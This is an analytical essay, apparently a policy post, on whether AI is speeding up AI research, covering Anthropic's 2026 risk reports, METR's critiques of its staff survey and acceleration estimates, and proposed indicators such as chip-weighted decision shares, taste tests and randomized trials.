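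The lower of OpenAI's two levels is equivalent to giving each researcher one engineering assistant. That at most doubles the labour, which by the same arithmetic raises the overall pace to about 1.2 times normal. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research scientist or five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If chips keep supplying half of normal progress, software would have to improve nine times as fast as normal to reach that pace. On the gradual path, extended backwards, a company would pass 1.2 times the normal pace around the start of 2026 and reach five times in early 2028, so nearly all the acceleration would happen between the two levels.

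Measuring the pace of progress avoids having to pick a human level, but a measurement takes months and describes the past. Anthropic addresses the delay by including expected progress, which brings back the original disagreement. Someone who expects a plateau could accept every measurement and still deny that the threshold had been met.

### The February report and its survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was far from able to automate the work. The new policy no longer had an entry-level threshold, but the argument still relied on comparing the model with an entry-level researcher, since a model that couldn't replace one couldn't replace the whole staff.

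Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. In another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could rule out equivalence only below 0.6. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether better tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not. They said that the model could not manage vague, week-long tasks, did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities, and lacked taste.

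METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have encouraged low answers.

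Five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

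The sample was also too small for a precise estimate. Five out of 16 is 31%, but even if the 16 had been a random sample, the true share among all staff could have been anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

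Its objection to the logic has since become more important. Ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration, because AI could take over the engineering, the running of experiments and the analysis while people kept control of the overall direction. There was some sign of this in the survey, where respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, even though none of them accepted it in the end as a substitute for a newcomer. Anthropic's early attempt to track the pace of improvement showed steady progress, though Anthropic had low confidence in the result.

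### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's next report, published in August, covered February to July and rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February, though the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), described the rating as unchanged but held with less conviction. Anthropic said it saw signs of acceleration, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements.

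The public version of the August report said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

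METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No measurement available in 2026 could have distinguished 1.97 from 2. METR's October estimate of 1.9 was uncertain enough that, if its errors are roughly lognormal, the true figure had about a 40% chance of being above 2. A company can call such a result below the threshold, and a critic can call it at the threshold, without either misreporting it.

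In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on November 6 that it seemed to have already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

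Acting on an expected doubling gives more warning than waiting for a confirmed one. But the decision is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on unreleased models and on how much research will speed up as they improve. If judgment is the main bottleneck, Anthropic may have declared the threshold met a year or more before the large acceleration arrives.

Declaring early that models meet the threshold would not burden Anthropic much. Once they meet it, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version of any risk report with important redactions and publish comments on it. The policy also lists plans for stronger security and detailed logs of AI development. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in limited cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Declaring late could mean a year of very fast progress without the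 outside review. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter precautions, may be sensible.

### Indicators that work under either view

Companies and outside evaluators could track several indicators that would be useful whichever view is right. The table shows the pattern each view predicts.

| Indicator | If the amount of labour matters most | If the best people's judgment matters most |
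|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, adjusted for chips | Keeps rising as AI labour grows | Levels off, then jumps |
| Share of research decisions made by AI | Pace rises well before AI makes the big decisions | Pace jumps when AI makes the big decisions well |
| Taste tests against ranked researchers | Large speed-up before AI reaches the median | Largest speed-up as AI nears the top |
| Gains by seniority | Similar at every rank | Company gains most from help for its top staff |
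| Hiring and pay | Demand falls for ordinary staff and stars together | Offers to stars stay high until AI matches them |
| Trials that remove AI help | Large loss even if people make all the decisions | Largest loss when AI has been choosing experiments |

Pace is the most direct indicator because it measures the effect itself, but the measurement is becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. In its review of the February report, METR recommended also tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Growth in experiment compute should be tracked too, because without that data nobody can rule out that extra chips explain much of this year's acceleration.

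Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the information in it can be up to 30 days old when published. On the gradual path, the extra speed from AI doubles every six months, so a quarterly figure would be much more useful.

#### Who makes the decisions

To find the share of decisions that AI makes, a company could record who proposed each experiment, who approved it and how many chips it used. The company has to weight each decision by the number of chips involved. If AI chooses 900 small experiments and people choose 100 large ones that each use 90 times as many chips, AI makes 90% of the decisions but controls only about 9% of the computing power. If the best people's judgment is the bottleneck, the 9% is the figure to monitor.

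Anthropic already collects data on how much of its research AI has automated. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. A straight extrapolation assumes that the last and largest decisions are no harder to hand over to AI than the earlier ones. People who stress research taste would dispute that.

These records would be easy to distort, even unintentionally. A researcher who approves every suggestion from an AI would still be recorded as the person in charge. To check, the company could run a small random sample of the proposals its researchers reject. If these do as well as the approved ones, the researchers' approval adds nothing and AI already supplies the judgment.

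#### Testing taste against known ranks

Existing tests of research taste compare AI with recruited specialists, but nobody knows how those specialists would rank inside a leading company. A company could instead take pairs of its own past experiments, hide the results, and ask both its staff and its models which experiment turned out better. If managers had ranked the staff beforehand, the comparison would show whether the AI matches the median researcher, the best, or someone in between. The experiments would have to be newer than the models' training data.

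Small samples are an obstacle. If median researchers pick the better experiment 65% of the time and the best researchers 75% of the time, a test needs about 325 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while the TASTE benchmark had 92. But the company has already paid for the experiments, and ten people at each rank could divide the work, judging about 33 pairs each. This would compare groups rather than individuals, which is enough for the purpose. The test would leave out directions that nobody at the company had thought of trying, so an AI could pass and still be poor at finding new ones.

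#### Seniority, hiring and pay

Breaking down AI's gains by seniority would show whether AI is strengthening the best researchers or replacing them. The most useful figure is the gap between top-ranked and median-ranked staff when both use AI. If the gap widens, judgment is becoming more valuable. If it closes because median staff have caught up, AI is probably supplying the judgment they lacked. A company of 1,000 has only 100 people in its top tenth, so year-to-year changes would be noisy, but the company could publish averages without identifying anyone.

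Hiring and pay are the easiest indicators for outsiders to follow. If leading companies stopped hiring ordinary engineers but still offered stars tens of millions of dollars, they would probably still depend on human judgment. If those offers fell while revenue and chip spending kept growing, that would suggest AI was taking over the stars' work. Pay is weak evidence by itself, but it is hard to fake, because a company that held its offers down to hide a breakthrough would lose people it still needed.

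#### Taking the AI away

Trials give the best evidence of AI's effects, but they are getting harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two complications in its trials with software developers. Developers withheld some tasks from the trials because they expected AI to speed them up, which biases the results against finding a benefit. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the time a task takes no longer measures the effort it needs. METR has been exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of the agents' transcripts.

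A company could avoid the first problem by assigning people to the trial at random rather than letting them choose which tasks to include. Suppose a company of 1,000 researchers takes AI away from 50 of them for two weeks and compares them with 50 others who keep it. If AI doubles their output, the company loses 50 person-weeks of work, about 0.1% of its year. If the spread in researchers' output is s = 0.5, the trial would measure the gain to within a factor of about 1.2. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a doubling from no gain, but not from a 1.7-fold gain.

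Two weeks is also too short to see the benefits of better research directions. A longer trial could let both groups use AI for coding, but let only one use it to propose and choose experiments. The difference in their results would measure how much the AI's taste contributes, which no published figure does. This trial would cost more, since research projects take months and whole teams would have to take part.

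#### Secrecy and gaming

Companies can reasonably object to publishing all this because even a simple ratio could help their rivals speed up. If a company announced that letting AI choose experiments had doubled its progress, its rivals would know what to try next.

Outside reviewers can reduce the problem by examining the full data and publishing only whether an indicator has passed an agreed level. In its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing. Such reviews still depend on the company's cooperation. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to demand an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not asked for one. Mowshowitz would have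 Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment, an idea he credits to journalist Kelsey Piper.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to game the measurements. It could tune its models to the benchmarks that measure pace, word its surveys to get reassuring answers, or redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Several indicators make this harder, because a company that understated its acceleration would also have to explain why its teams slowed down severely without AI or why it had stopped recruiting. An outside body could keep some test tasks secret and fix the survey questions in advance. It could keep reporting results against the old wording whenever a company changed a threshold, as Anthropic did in February, April and July of 2026.
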